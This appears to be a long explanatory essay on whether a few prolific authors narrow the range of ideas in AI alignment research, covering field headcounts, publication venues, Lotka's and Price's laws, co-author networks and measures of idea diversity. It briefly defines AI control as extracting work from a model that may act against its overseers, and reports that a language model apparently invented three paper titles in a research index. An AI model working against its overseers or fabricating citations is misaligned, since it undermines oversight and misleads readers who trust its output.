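# Do a few prolific authors narrow the range of ideas in alignment research?

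## The question and the field it concerns

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers misuse, computer security and government policy. Some alignment researchers train current models to be honest. Others look for ways to supervise a model whose work no human can easily check, or use mathematics to work out what would keep a very capable system under control. No one has shown that any of these approaches will work for systems far beyond human ability, and researchers disagree about which is most likely to. The range of ideas matters because, while the answer is unknown, a field that pursues only a few approaches may miss one that would work.

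In most research fields, a small share of authors write a large share of the papers. Alfred Lotka and Derek de Solla Price each proposed a formula for this pattern. Alignment research also has prolific authors. The question is whether they narrow the range of ideas the whole field pursues and, if so, what forums, funders and training programmes can do about it.

### How many people do this work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed count. The post lists organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates the full-time staff of each, for a 2025 total of 604 people at 67 active organisations. The same author's estimate for 2022 was about 300. Roughly 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025, up from 100 in 2022. The combined 2022 total of 400 matches the figure in Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on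 reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

These numbers are rough. For each organisation, the author consulted team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post's comments describe as "an intuitive guess". The method can miss academics whose groups are not labelled as safety groups. One commenter noticed that the 2025 version had revised the figures for earlier years upwards, and reasoned that if people are still being found years after they joined the field, the true present number is probably 50 to 100% higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200. The author replied that the revision came partly from adding organisations and partly from a simpler model, in which every organisation has its present headcount for every year since its founding. This inflates the early figures (the author conceded that about 50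 people for 2015 was too high), so the author's fitted growth rate of 21% a year is probably too low. Doubling in three years would require about 26% a year.

Only partial figures are available for 2026. Growth of 21% would bring the 2025 count to about 730, but this is an extrapolation, and nobody has gone through the organisations again. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the leading AI companies and remarked that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, the count was about 373 out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The 2025 list had only 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and left out xAI. Hiring can hardly explain a fourfold difference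 within a few months, so most of it must come from who counts as safety staff. Mentat notes that the column's figure has no clear definition.

The definition came into open dispute in June 2026, when two people who work in AI safety, though not on alignment, posted *PSA* on LessWrong. Its full title says that almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment, which means aligning systems that far surpass people at nearly everything. *PSA* lists only a few exceptions, which are the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group; probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered academics and independents. According to *PSA*, most of the rest of the field does indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, studying how misalignment arises, advising on policy, or designing safeguards that would hold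 even if a model were misaligned. The two later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and added that they took no position on whether the field had its priorities wrong.

In a long reply to the post, one commenter estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". The commenter counted research on supervising capable models, on how training generalises and on what happens inside a network, because the lessons are likely to remain useful as systems improve. Another found the count inconsistent because it included the Alignment Research Center's speculative work on understanding networks from the inside but excluded everyone who builds on existing methods for the same purpose. A third asked whether the post meant finding a technique that works at any level of capability or one that works for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help to align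 their successors. The second kind may be much easier to find.

A few hundred researchers seems the better estimate of the field's size for most purposes, because the shorter list assumes that work on present models will not carry over to future ones, which is what the two sides dispute. The choice of definition can greatly change how varied the field appears, since the narrow one covers only a handful of small groups, while the broad one covers hundreds of people, most of them doing incremental work.

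On either definition the field is small. In the 2025 list, six organisations employed about a third of the technical staff, while more than half of the active organisations had five people or fewer. Some lines of work have only one full-time researcher, as Steven Byrnes is for the safety of brain-like AI. In such cases, the field narrows if that person produces less, not more. Findings from physics or biomedicine, where many thousands of authors share a subject, may therefore not apply to alignment research.

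### Where the work appears

Alignment researchers publish in several places, and each shows a different part of the field. They usually post formal papers first on arXiv, a free online archive that doesn't require peer review. They then submit some of these to the three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which reject most submissions. The three together accepted fewer than ten AI safety papers in 2019, but in 2026 ICML and ICLR alone accepted about a thousand. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also publish research on their own websites, where they decide what to release and when.

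Much of the rest appears on two linked forums. LessWrong is a public discussion site that has long covered AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site where only approved members can post, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Posts go up immediately, without review. Readers vote on them, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how many other people see each post. The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, works similarly but has more posts about funding and careers.

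A count of authors depends heavily on which venues it covers. AI control, the attempt to get useful work safely out of a model that might be working against its overseers, has barely appeared at the three conferences, although *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the headcount of Redwood Research, the organisation best known for it, at ten. A count of conference papers misses someone who writes fifty forum essays on the theory of agents, and a count of forum posts may miss a professor with fifty conference papers. A measure drawn from one venue therefore describes that venue's habits rather than the field's.

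### What counts as a research agenda

A research agenda is a line of work with shared aims or methods, usually spanning several papers. It is a more useful unit than the paper for measuring the range of ideas, because ten papers that apply one method to ten models add less variety than two papers that understand the problem differently.

Mechanistic interpretability is an agenda of this kind. Its researchers try to find which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, then alter those parts to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. The work needs trained models and computing power, and each experiment is easy to write up as a conference paper. Agent foundations researchers instead ask what it means, mathematically, for a system to have goals and beliefs when it is itself part of the world it reasons about, and whether its goals would survive if it rewrote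 its own code. This work needs no trained model and produces definitions, proofs and arguments, many of which appear as forum posts. Adding up the organisations in the 2025 list gives about 120 people for interpretability and eight for agent foundations. The gap is real, but the figures are rough because the list assigns each organisation to one category, which puts all forty of its Anthropic researchers under interpretability.

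Deciding where one research agenda ends and another begins takes judgement. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a long catalogue of active work, assigns each piece of work to a single cluster and says that even a list of links is "plenty subjective". It was compiled because the field had almost no shared knowledge of who was doing what, which lines of research had been abandoned and which had only changed their names. Renaming complicates measurement because an old agenda under a new name looks like a new idea. Indexes can also contain errors. A commenter on a later one, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, reported that the entry for the commenter's own group listed three outputs whose titles matched no real paper or post, apparently because a language model had invented them.

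### Output, attention and money

People who worry that a few authors dominate a field may mean any of three things. Output concentration is inequality in how many papers or posts each author writes. Attention concentration is inequality in how many citations, votes and readers each author gets. Funding concentration is inequality in how much money each researcher or group receives, but the money may also come from only a few funders. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety.

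An author's output, readership and funding can vary independently. One author may post every week to almost no readers, while another writes a single paper that every newcomer reads. A company team may have a large budget but publish little because its employer keeps the results private. An author with almost no readers can hardly narrow anyone's thinking, however much he or she writes. If prolific authors do have an effect, it presumably comes from attention or money, so counting only papers would measure the wrong thing.

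None of the three establishes how varied the ideas are, either. Suppose that one field has ten authors, one of whom writes half of the papers and spreads them over five agendas. In a second field, ten authors write equally many papers, all on the same agenda. The first field has more concentrated output but a wider range of ideas. Concentration and range are therefore separate quantities, and evidence is needed to determine whether one affects the other.

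### Two accounts of what prolific authors do

People who suspect that prolific authors narrow a field reason as follows. A few authors write most of the literature. Newcomers learn the subject from it and adopt its problems, its vocabulary and its sense of what a good result looks like. When they apply for a grant or a place on a training programme, the people who choose among them are often the same established authors, or people who learned from them, and they find a familiar proposal easier to judge and trust. The newcomers who succeed go on to write more of the same. Early recognition also tends to bring further recognition, which sociologists call the Matthew effect, and this adds to the lead of established lines of research. Meanwhile, nobody works on other ideas for long enough to find out whether they are any good.

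This is easiest to picture in training programmes. In a typical fellowship, a senior researcher proposes a project and a junior one spends some months on it. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collected the projects offered by four such programmes. Garg reasoned that each project shows the agenda a senior researcher is following and is a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

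However, the chain depends on every step, and each could fail. Newcomers might read the leading authors to find what those authors have missed. Funders might prefer an unusual proposal, if only because it is easier to remember. And if the leading authors work on very different agendas, imitating them would reproduce that variety.

The rival account starts from the same fact but concludes that prolific authors widen the range of ideas. An author with a long record can spend two years on something that may not work, which a researcher on a short grant usually cannot. If the attempt succeeds, or only looks promising, others join and the field gains a new agenda. The Alignment Research Center may be an example. *PSA* describes its work as a research bet by one person, Paul Christiano, and it comes first on the post's short list of direct work on superintelligence. Prolific authors also tend to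 have many collaborators. Someone who writes with a theory group one year and an experimental group the next can carry a method between people who would otherwise never read each other's work. On this account, limiting the most productive authors would deprive the field of some of its new lines of research and many of its connections between groups.

Both accounts could be true of different people, or of one person at different stages of a career. But the range of ideas can also shrink for reasons that have little to do with authors, which neither account covers. One commenter on *PSA* argued that theoretical alignment work is in a slump because large language models were developed without any deep theory of intelligence, and it isn't obvious where abstract work fits in. Another answered that the Alignment Research Center's theory does apply to such models, but agreed that incremental work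 looks more attractive as the systems improve, because present problems increasingly resemble the ones people had feared. If so, researchers would have crowded into experiments on language models even if every author in the field had written the same amount. A rise in the concentration of authorship alongside a fall in the variety of ideas would then be weak evidence that prolific authors caused the narrowing.

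The first step is to count output, specifying whose output and in which venues. The second is to measure the range of ideas separately, because otherwise the conclusion is built into the method. The third and hardest step is to test whether one affects the other, ideally in cases where an author's prominence changed for reasons unrelated to the merit of the ideas. Choosing a remedy and checking its results should come last, because the right remedy depends on where the narrowing happens. New voting rules on a forum will not help much if it happens when funders choose whom to support.

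## Counting how output is divided among authors

Researchers measure how concentrated output is by listing papers and their authors, then calculating the share that came from the most prolific authors. The arithmetic is simple, and published figures disagree mainly because researchers make different choices about which papers to include, which names belong to the same person and how to divide credit among co-authors.

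### Making the count

The first step is to choose a corpus, the set of papers to count. Definitions of AI safety research differ so widely that one corpus can be more than a hundred times the size of another. The Emerging Technology Observatory's research tracking page, *AI safety*, puts the number of AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 at about 31,270. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 6,442 papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, nearly half of them about AI ethics (bias, fairness, accountability) rather than safety. A group of social science PhD students picked 200 papers by hand from 2015 to 2025, including only what practitioners regard as the canon.

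Which papers a database includes affects who looks prolific. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its compilers wrote that papers by Hendrycks, a prolific machine-learning researcher, were "very borderline" and that a fresh classification would probably leave them out. The compiler thought the work was good but would have happened even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. One such judgement can remove a prolific author from the count. The compilers also found papers mostly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following the references in review articles, and both methods favour people who are already well known.

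Counting by name splits a person who publishes under two spellings into two less prolific authors, and merges two people who share a name into one more prolific author. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) cleaned the names on computer science papers from 2010 to 2025, which lowered their count of authors for 2025 by only 1.4%. An error that small hardly affects an average, but it can matter at the top of a ranking, where a few people decide the result. When a LessWrong user charted the site's hundred most prolific authors in 2018, one writer pointed out that he was on the chart twice, under two accounts.

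An author's count depends on how joint papers are credited. Whole counting gives every co-author one full paper. Fractional counting divides the paper equally, so each of four co-authors gets a quarter. First-author counting credits only the first-listed author. The choice of method can reverse a ranking. Suppose a company researcher has ten papers, each with twenty authors, and a theorist has written two papers alone. Whole counting puts the company researcher ahead by ten to two, while fractional counting puts the theorist ahead by two to a half.

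Fractional counting comes closest to measuring effort, and its total always equals the number of papers. But a senior researcher who supervises a dozen fellows in a year may be listed last on a dozen papers. Whole counting reflects that person's influence on what newcomers study, fractional counting gives it less weight, and first-author counting leaves it out. Alignment research has many such supervisors, as well as company papers with dozens of authors, so a count of the field should give both whole and fractional figures.

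The result is a table of how many authors wrote one paper, how many wrote two, and so on. Researchers can calculate two summary measures directly from it. A top share is the fraction of output that comes from the most productive 1% or 10% of authors. The Gini coefficient is a single number that is 0 if everyone wrote the same amount and close to 1 if one person wrote nearly everything. Many researchers also fit a formula to the table, which lets them compare fields of different sizes but introduces additional errors.

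### Lotka's law

Lotka, an American statistician, published the best-known formula for how output is divided among authors in 1926. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) describes his method. He counted the entries for each name beginning with A or B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916, which gave him 6,891 chemists with 22,934 works. For physics he used Felix Auerbach's historical tables of outstanding contributions up to 1900, which gave him 1,325 names and 3,398 works. He credited each joint paper to its senior author alone. About 58% of the chemists had a single entry. At the other extreme, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346.

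Lotka found that the number of authors fell steadily as the number of papers rose, in a pattern close to

share of authors with x papers = C / xⁿ

where n was 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. Rounding n to 2 gives his "inverse square law". The constant C has to make the shares add up to one, so it equals 1/ζ(n), where ζ(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2ⁿ + 1/3ⁿ + … (the Riemann zeta function). This is also the share of authors with exactly one paper, since 1ⁿ is 1. At n = 2 the sum is about 1.645, so 61% of authors write one paper. A quarter as many (15% of all authors) write two, and a ninth as many (7%) write three.

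The quarter and the ninth are fractions of the number of authors with one paper, not of all authors. Bensman and Smolinsky treat them as fractions of all authors in an illustration that divides 1,000 authors into 600 with one paper, 250 with two, 111 with three and 63 with four. These four groups alone add up to 1,024.

A larger exponent means fewer prolific authors, because the number of authors falls faster as the number of papers per author rises. At n = 3, 83% of authors write one paper and only 3% write three. By most measures, output in a field with a high exponent is less concentrated than in a field with n = 2.

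### Price's law

In 1963, Price, a historian of science, proposed that half of the papers in a field come from a group whose size is the square root of the field's total number of authors. Ten people would write half of the papers in a field of 100 authors, and 100 people would write half in a field of 10,000.

A table often used to teach Lotka's law can test this. It starts with 100 authors who wrote one paper each, applies the inverse square law up to ten papers per author, and rounds each count to a whole number.

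| Papers each | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 100 | 25 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The table has 155 authors and 294 papers. The square root of 155 is a little over 12, and the top 12 authors wrote 10 + 9 + 8 + 8 + 7 + 7 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 82 papers, or 28%. The top 32 or so account for half of the total. The Gini coefficient is 0.37.

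The gap grows with the size of the field. If the same table starts with 10,000 one-paper authors and runs up to 100 papers, it has about 16,350 authors. The square root of that number is about 128, and the top 128 authors wrote about 16% of the papers. Lotka's law and Price's law therefore cannot both describe a large field, at least when the table stops at the paper count where the expected number of authors falls to about one.

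The table's cutoff strongly affects the results, because at n = 2 the formula has no finite average. Each tenfold extension of the table, from 10 papers per author to 100 and from 100 to 1,000, adds roughly the same number of papers to the total. Anyone who calculates a top share from the formula alone therefore in effect chooses the answer by choosing the length of the longest publication list.

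Lotka's own data are a better test, and they also count against Price. They cover 6,891 chemists, and the square root of that number is 83. Chemists with more than 30 entries wrote 3,818 works between them. There must have been at least twelve such chemists, since nobody had more than 346 entries. If there were exactly twelve, and the other 71 chemists in the top 83 had 30 entries each, the top 83 would have written 5,948 works, or 26% of the total. That is the most they could have written. By the same reasoning, the top 36 physicists wrote at most 26% of the works in their field's data.

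### Where the fits go wrong

When Lotka estimated his exponents, he left out every chemist with more than 30 works and every physicist with more than 17, because so few people had written that many that the counts at each level were erratic. Bensman and Smolinsky calculate that this removed 17% of the chemists' works and 13% of the physicists'. That might be tolerable in a study of typical authors, but a study of prolific authors needs the data he removed.

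He then plotted the logarithm of the share of authors against the logarithm of the number of papers and fitted a straight line to the points, whose slope gave the exponent. Statisticians now regard this method as unreliable, partly because it gives every point equal weight. The point for authors with 25 papers, which may represent a handful of people, counts as much as the point for authors with one paper, which represents thousands.

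In *Discrete Power Law with Exponential Cutoff and Lotka's Law*, Smolinsky (2015) fitted the exponent to the full chemistry data in five ways. The results ran from 1.81 for an ordinary straight line to 1.97 for maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed counts most probable. The data were the same each time, so these differences come entirely from the method. If studies of two fields report exponents of 1.8 and 2.0, the fitting methods alone may therefore explain the gap.

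Smolinsky also tried a formula in which very long publication lists are rarer than Lotka's law predicts, and it fitted much better. It multiplies the share of authors with a given number of papers by a factor that shrinks as that number grows, to about 0.6 at 30 papers and 0.18 at 100. Smolinsky warned that with almost 7,000 authors even a trivial misfit can look significant, and that for both formulas the largest gap from the data was among authors with one paper, not among the prolific. A rough check still supports the idea that there were fewer very prolific authors than Lotka's law predicts. The inverse square law predicts about 137 chemists with more than 30 entries, but there can have been no more than 123, because they had 3,818 works in total and at least 31 each.

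Joint papers cause a different problem. Lotka largely avoided it by crediting only the senior author, though he noted that Abderhalden's total therefore included other people's work. Modern studies often give every co-author full credit. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, searched a database for "artificial intelligence" and found 9,734 papers from 2008 to 2017. They report 31,803 scientists, but this evidently counts people once for each paper they wrote, since their table of authors has only 23,460 people. Of these, 81% wrote one paper, and the exponent was 2.84.

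The figure of 2.84 is not good evidence that AI research is far less concentrated than chemistry was a century ago. Large teams add many people who appear only once, most of whom Lotka's method would have left out. A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" also misses papers on neural networks or computer vision that never use it, including work by many of the field's most active authors, so someone with forty papers in the field may appear in the table with one.

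The fit has its own weaknesses. The table lists 26 authors with nine papers and 65 with ten, which makes sense only if the last row holds everyone with ten or more, but the straight line treats all 65 as having exactly ten. Without that row, the same method gives 3.03. The abstract says that the inverse square law holds, but the test in the paper rejects it by a wide margin. The law predicts that 61% of authors have one paper, which is 20 percentage points below the true share, and the test allows a gap of less than two points.

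Price's law still doesn't hold. Under it, the top 153 authors (the square root of 23,460) would have about half of the author credits, but they had only about 5%.

| Data | Authors | Square root | Share of output from that many top authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching table | 155 | 12 | 28% |
| Lotka's physicists | 1,325 | 36 | at most 26% |
| Lotka's chemists | 6,891 | 83 | at most 26% |
| AI papers, Ahmad and colleagues | 23,460 | 153 | about 5% |

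A table of authors by number of papers avoids most of these errors, and anyone can recalculate the top shares from it. The fitted exponent is useful mainly when a study gives only the share of one-paper authors.

### Computer science since 2010

The number of computer science papers has risen so fast that many researchers suspect the most productive authors of flooding the field. Li and colleagues tested this on arXiv papers. Under fractional counting, the number of papers in a year equals the number of authors multiplied by their average output. On a logarithmic scale, growth in papers is therefore exactly the sum of growth in authors and growth in output per author.

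Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the number of authors grew slightly faster than the number of papers, so the average author's fractional output fell from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50. The average author's name appeared on more papers, rising from 1.54 a year to 2.36, but the average paper went from 2.6 authors to 4.8, which more than offset the increase. *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science* (2019) had found the same pattern at leading conferences, where the number of authors grew 50% faster than the number of papers.

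Authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their fractional output by 41%, from 0.70 papers to 0.99. The average for the whole field hardly changed because about 204,000 newcomers, two-thirds of all authors in 2025, wrote only a third of a paper each.

Output also became more unequal among continuing authors. Li and colleagues sorted authors into twenty groups by how much they had written in 2018–2020, then followed those who published in both 2021 and 2025. The Gini coefficient rose in all twenty groups under both fractional and first-author counting. In the top group by first-author papers, the average rose by about a third while the median stayed at two papers a year, because a minority had begun to publish more than colleagues with similar records. Some divergence would appear in any group that starts with similar output, because careers develop differently. But inequality among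 all authors also rose, by more than in any other four-year period since 2010.

Even so, very productive authors wrote a modest share of the total. In 2025, about 2,500 people had fractional credit for more than four papers. They made up 0.8% of authors and wrote about 11% of the output, based on Li and colleagues' figures for each group. The group's membership also changed after 2021. More than half of its output came from people who had published in 2021 but had credit for four papers or fewer that year, and only a third came from people who already had credit for more than four.

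Figures for Poland as a whole are similar at the very top. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026), a study of 144,314 scientists there, cites the pair's earlier finding that the top 1% write about a tenth of the country's papers and the top 10% about half, proportions that have held for three decades. The study's new measure gives much more weight to articles in prestigious journals, so it mixes output with attention. By that measure, computer science and mathematics are among the less concentrated subjects, while medicine and physics are among the most concentrated.

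Like computer science, alignment research has grown quickly and takes in many newcomers, and it publishes through many of the same conferences. Average output per author could therefore stay flat even if a few long-standing authors wrote far more than before. Detecting this would require tracking the same people's output over several years. Comparing one year's ranking with the next would mix changes in how much people write with changes in who is in the field.

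### Alignment papers at conferences

Roytburg and Miller made the largest count that covers alignment research. They started with 102,329 conference papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers mainly about something else. The remaining 6,442 papers had 20,690 authors, of whom 4,564 had two or more papers.

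That leaves 16,126 people, or 78%, with one paper each. Roytburg and Miller did not fit Lotka's law to their data, but the share of one-paper authors implies an exponent. Under the law that share is 1/ζ(n), so ζ(n) is 1.283 and n is about 2.67. If the rest of the table follows the formula, which nobody has checked, the top 10% of authors would have about 38% of the author credits and the top 1% about 15%.

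Price's law would require the most prolific authors to have far more papers. Under the law, half of all credits would go to the square root of the number of authors, here 144 of 20,690. The other 20,546 have at least 24,966 credits between them, because each has at least one paper and 4,420 have two or more. To match that total, the top 144 would need to average about 173 papers each in six years at twelve conferences. Errors in the data could not plausibly account for so large a gap.

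The exponent of 2.67 probably makes alignment output look more evenly spread than it is. Roytburg and Miller counted conference papers but left out arXiv preprints, journal articles, company reports and forum posts. Someone with one conference paper and thirty essays on the Alignment Forum is therefore counted as a one-paper author. So is a newcomer who has had only a year to publish, and a rapidly growing field has many newcomers. Both cases raise the exponent. Leaving out other venues matters most for people at the centre of alignment research, since they are the most likely to publish in several places. A computer vision specialist who once wrote about robustness is probably a one-paper author however the field's output is counted.

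The corpus also covers a wider field than alignment. Only 2,874 of the papers matched safety keywords alone, and those keywords include "robustness" and "explainability", which people study for many reasons. The exponent for alignment research could be well below 2.67, but the published figures don't show how far below.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people from the same community, either safety or ethics. They then removed the authors with the most links and measured again.

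| Authors removed | Links within one community |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% |
| 100 | 85.8% |
| 200 | 89.7% |
| 300 | 90.5% |
| 400 | 90.7% |

On this evidence, the best-connected authors connect the two communities. That fits the account in which prominent authors carry ideas between groups, and it is some of the only evidence on the point from AI safety itself. But the test ranked people by their number of co-author links, not papers, and a single paper with fifty authors gives each of them 49 links. Someone who writes with many people is also more likely to have worked on both subjects at some point, even with no talent for combining them. The calculation also assumes that nobody adapts, but if a well-connected professor left the field, some of their former co-authors would start working together.

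Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. This result needs similar caution, because the figure was still 53% when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" over the same network. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many links, and little of it comes from any special position between the two subjects.

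### A network of 200 papers

The PhD students who picked 200 papers by hand drew a co-author network of only alignment and safety research. Their papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, or about nine different authors for every paper, compared with three in the conference corpus. They gave each pair of co-authors on a paper a link of strength 1/√(n−1), where n is the number of authors, so that the largest teams would not dominate the network. The link has strength 1 in a paper with two authors and 0.1 in a paper with 101.

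More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% listed more than one affiliation across their papers, but these people made up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain between two others. Most had moved between universities and companies mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more of the papers than any university did, but they ranked well below the leading universities for connections with other institutions.

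Commenters objected to the corpus. One noted that MATS, a fellowship that pairs junior researchers with established mentors, has contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding similar programmes' lists would bring the total to 400 or 500. The same commenter suggested that universities might appear so central partly because fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions. The students replied that some fellows might also list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. Another commenter argued that the selection reflected what a few communities treat as canonical, and noted that Google Scholar lists around 5,000 papers citing one paper in the corpus. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis on a larger corpus. They had considered searching by keyword but feared that this would give a distorted picture of a field with such varied vocabulary.

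The students' corpus is also hard to use for measuring how concentrated output is. They found papers partly by looking up prominent researchers on Google Scholar, and they checked their choices against reading lists, so the corpus will contain more papers by prominent researchers than a random sample would, whatever the true distribution. It can show how people who write well-known papers connect with each other, but not what share of alignment research they write, and the students did not claim that it could.

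### Posts on the forums

No one appears to have published a count of posts per author for the Alignment Forum, or for the alignment posts on LessWrong. A 2018 chart counted posts by LessWrong's hundred most prolific authors since the site began, but it covered every subject and leaves out everything posted since. An analysis of the EA Forum in 2023 found posts and comments so unequally spread among users that its author needed a logarithmic scale to plot them. The accounts with the most posts that year included organizations such as EA Japan, EA Italy, 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety.

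This gap would not be hard to fill. The forums make their posts available for download, and one person with some programming experience could produce a first table in a few days.

The download should record each post's identifier, date, authors, tags and length. Because the Alignment Forum and LessWrong share posts, the count must include each identifier only once. It would be best to make separate tables for the Alignment Forum and for all other LessWrong posts on AI. The Alignment Forum's membership rule excludes many occasional authors, which would lower the share of people with only one post. The wider LessWrong category includes them, along with news, commentary and fiction. If both tables showed the same few people far ahead of everyone else, the choice of which posts to count would matter less.

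Matching names to people takes more care on a forum than in a journal. Some people have two accounts, some write under pseudonyms, and one member of a team may post on behalf of the rest. Automatic matching will miss many of these cases, but a person could check the hundred busiest accounts, which determine the share of output credited to the most prolific authors. Posts from organisations' accounts should go in a separate table unless they list their authors.

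Posts also vary more than papers in length and purpose. Depending on the author, a long argument may appear as one post or as a series of twelve. Announcements, event notices and links to papers elsewhere are posts too. The count should therefore separate research from notices and give the number of words as well as the number of posts. An author who has the most posts but not the most words probably writes in instalments. Karma measures attention, so it belongs in a different table with other measures of attention.

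Deleted posts and accounts will be missing, so the table should give the download date. It should cover each calendar year as well as the whole period, because early members accumulate posts over a long period, which makes the forum look more concentrated than it was at any one time. To follow the method of Li and colleagues, it should also track people already active in an earlier period.

The last task is to combine posts with papers. Researchers have shared a dataset of alignment writing from several media, which could serve as a starting point. A paper and the post that announces it should count as one piece of work. Some pseudonymous accounts will be impossible to match, so the result should be a range between a figure that treats every unmatched account as a separate person and one that uses the most likely matches. If each item were also labeled with its research agenda, the same data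 could show whether the most prolific authors work on a few agendas or many.

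## Measuring the range of ideas

The range of ideas has three parts: how many agendas a field pursues, how evenly researchers spread their effort over them, and how much the agendas differ. People who study interdisciplinary research call these variety, balance and disparity. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, follow the science-policy scholar Andrew Stirling, who argued that diversity requires all three and that there is no obvious fourth. A field can gain on one of these measures while losing on another. For example, if twenty students each start a small variation on the most popular method, the field may gain twenty agendas while its papers become more similar on average.

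### Number

Counting agendas is the simplest measure, but it requires deciding what counts as an agenda. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, avoided that decision by counting distinct phrases in paper titles. The method removes general words such as "study" and "effect", treats the words left between them as phrases of up to three words, and counts how many of every 10,000 phrases are distinct. About 3,000 papers are needed to supply 10,000 phrases. Milojević calls the resulting count cognitive extent.

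The fixed quota matters because a larger set of titles contains more distinct phrases even if the subject is no broader. By this measure, the cognitive extent of physics, astronomy and biomedicine grew only a few-fold while the number of papers a year grew by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. When American physics journals published a fifth as many papers during the Second World War, their cognitive extent did not fall. In computational linguistics, which is close to much alignment work, the number of papers grew exponentially while the number of distinct scientific terms per quota rose more slowly, according to *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024).

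Alignment research is almost too small for this method. Milojević puts the minimum at about 1,000 phrases, or some 300 papers, and found that the distortion from small samples disappears only at 10,000 phrases. Roytburg and Miller's 6,442 conference papers would provide about two samples of 10,000 phrases, enough to compare an early period with a late one but not one year with the next. Machine-learning titles also often begin with an invented name for the method, which would count as a new idea. Milojević warns against comparing fields because disciplines word their titles differently, so the count could show whether alignment research has broadened but not whether it is broader than physics.

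### Evenness

A plain count gives an agenda with one paper the same weight as an agenda with a hundred. Two common measures correct for this, and both start from p, each agenda's share of the papers. Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p

which is zero when one agenda has every paper and highest when all agendas are the same size. Raising e to the power H turns it into an equivalent number of equal agendas. The other measure uses Σ p², which is the chance that two papers drawn at random belong to the same agenda (if the first goes back before the second draw). Its inverse, 1/Σ p², is the effective number of agendas.

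Suppose one agenda has 91% of the papers and nine others have 1% each. The plain count is ten, but the effective number is 1.2. The entropy version gives 1.6, because it gives small agendas somewhat more weight. Both measures combine the number of agendas with how evenly papers are spread among them. An effective number of five could mean five equal agendas or fifty very unequal ones, so the plain count should always appear beside it.

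### Distance

Researchers usually measure the distance between papers by using a language model to convert each paper's title and abstract into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings, so the cosine of the angle between their embeddings is close to 1. One minus the cosine is the distance between two papers, and the average distance over all pairs measures how spread out the field is. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses average cosine similarity to track how close AI safety papers are to AI ethics papers from year to year.

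The Rao-Stirling index combines distance with the shares:

Δ = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between agendas i and j, and the sum runs over every pair in both orders. The index is the average distance between the agendas of two papers drawn at random. A field split equally between two agendas 0.1 apart has an index of 0.05, while a field split equally between two agendas 0.9 apart has an index of 0.45, even though both have an effective number of two.

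The index can give odd results. When Leydesdorff and others ranked twenty cities by the diversity of their patents, Rotterdam and Jerusalem came out above Shanghai and Paris. Leydesdorff had objected in *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) that the formula has only two factors, distance and Σ p², and so cannot cover three separate concepts. Leydesdorff and colleagues propose multiplying three terms: the share of available categories in use, one minus the Gini coefficient, and the average distance between categories. On the same patents, this put Shanghai first and Rotterdam sixteenth. The new measure suits journals, which have a complete list of categories, better than alignment research, where nobody knows how many agendas are available. A user could substitute the largest number of agendas ever observed, but the score would then depend on how thorough the best past catalogue was.

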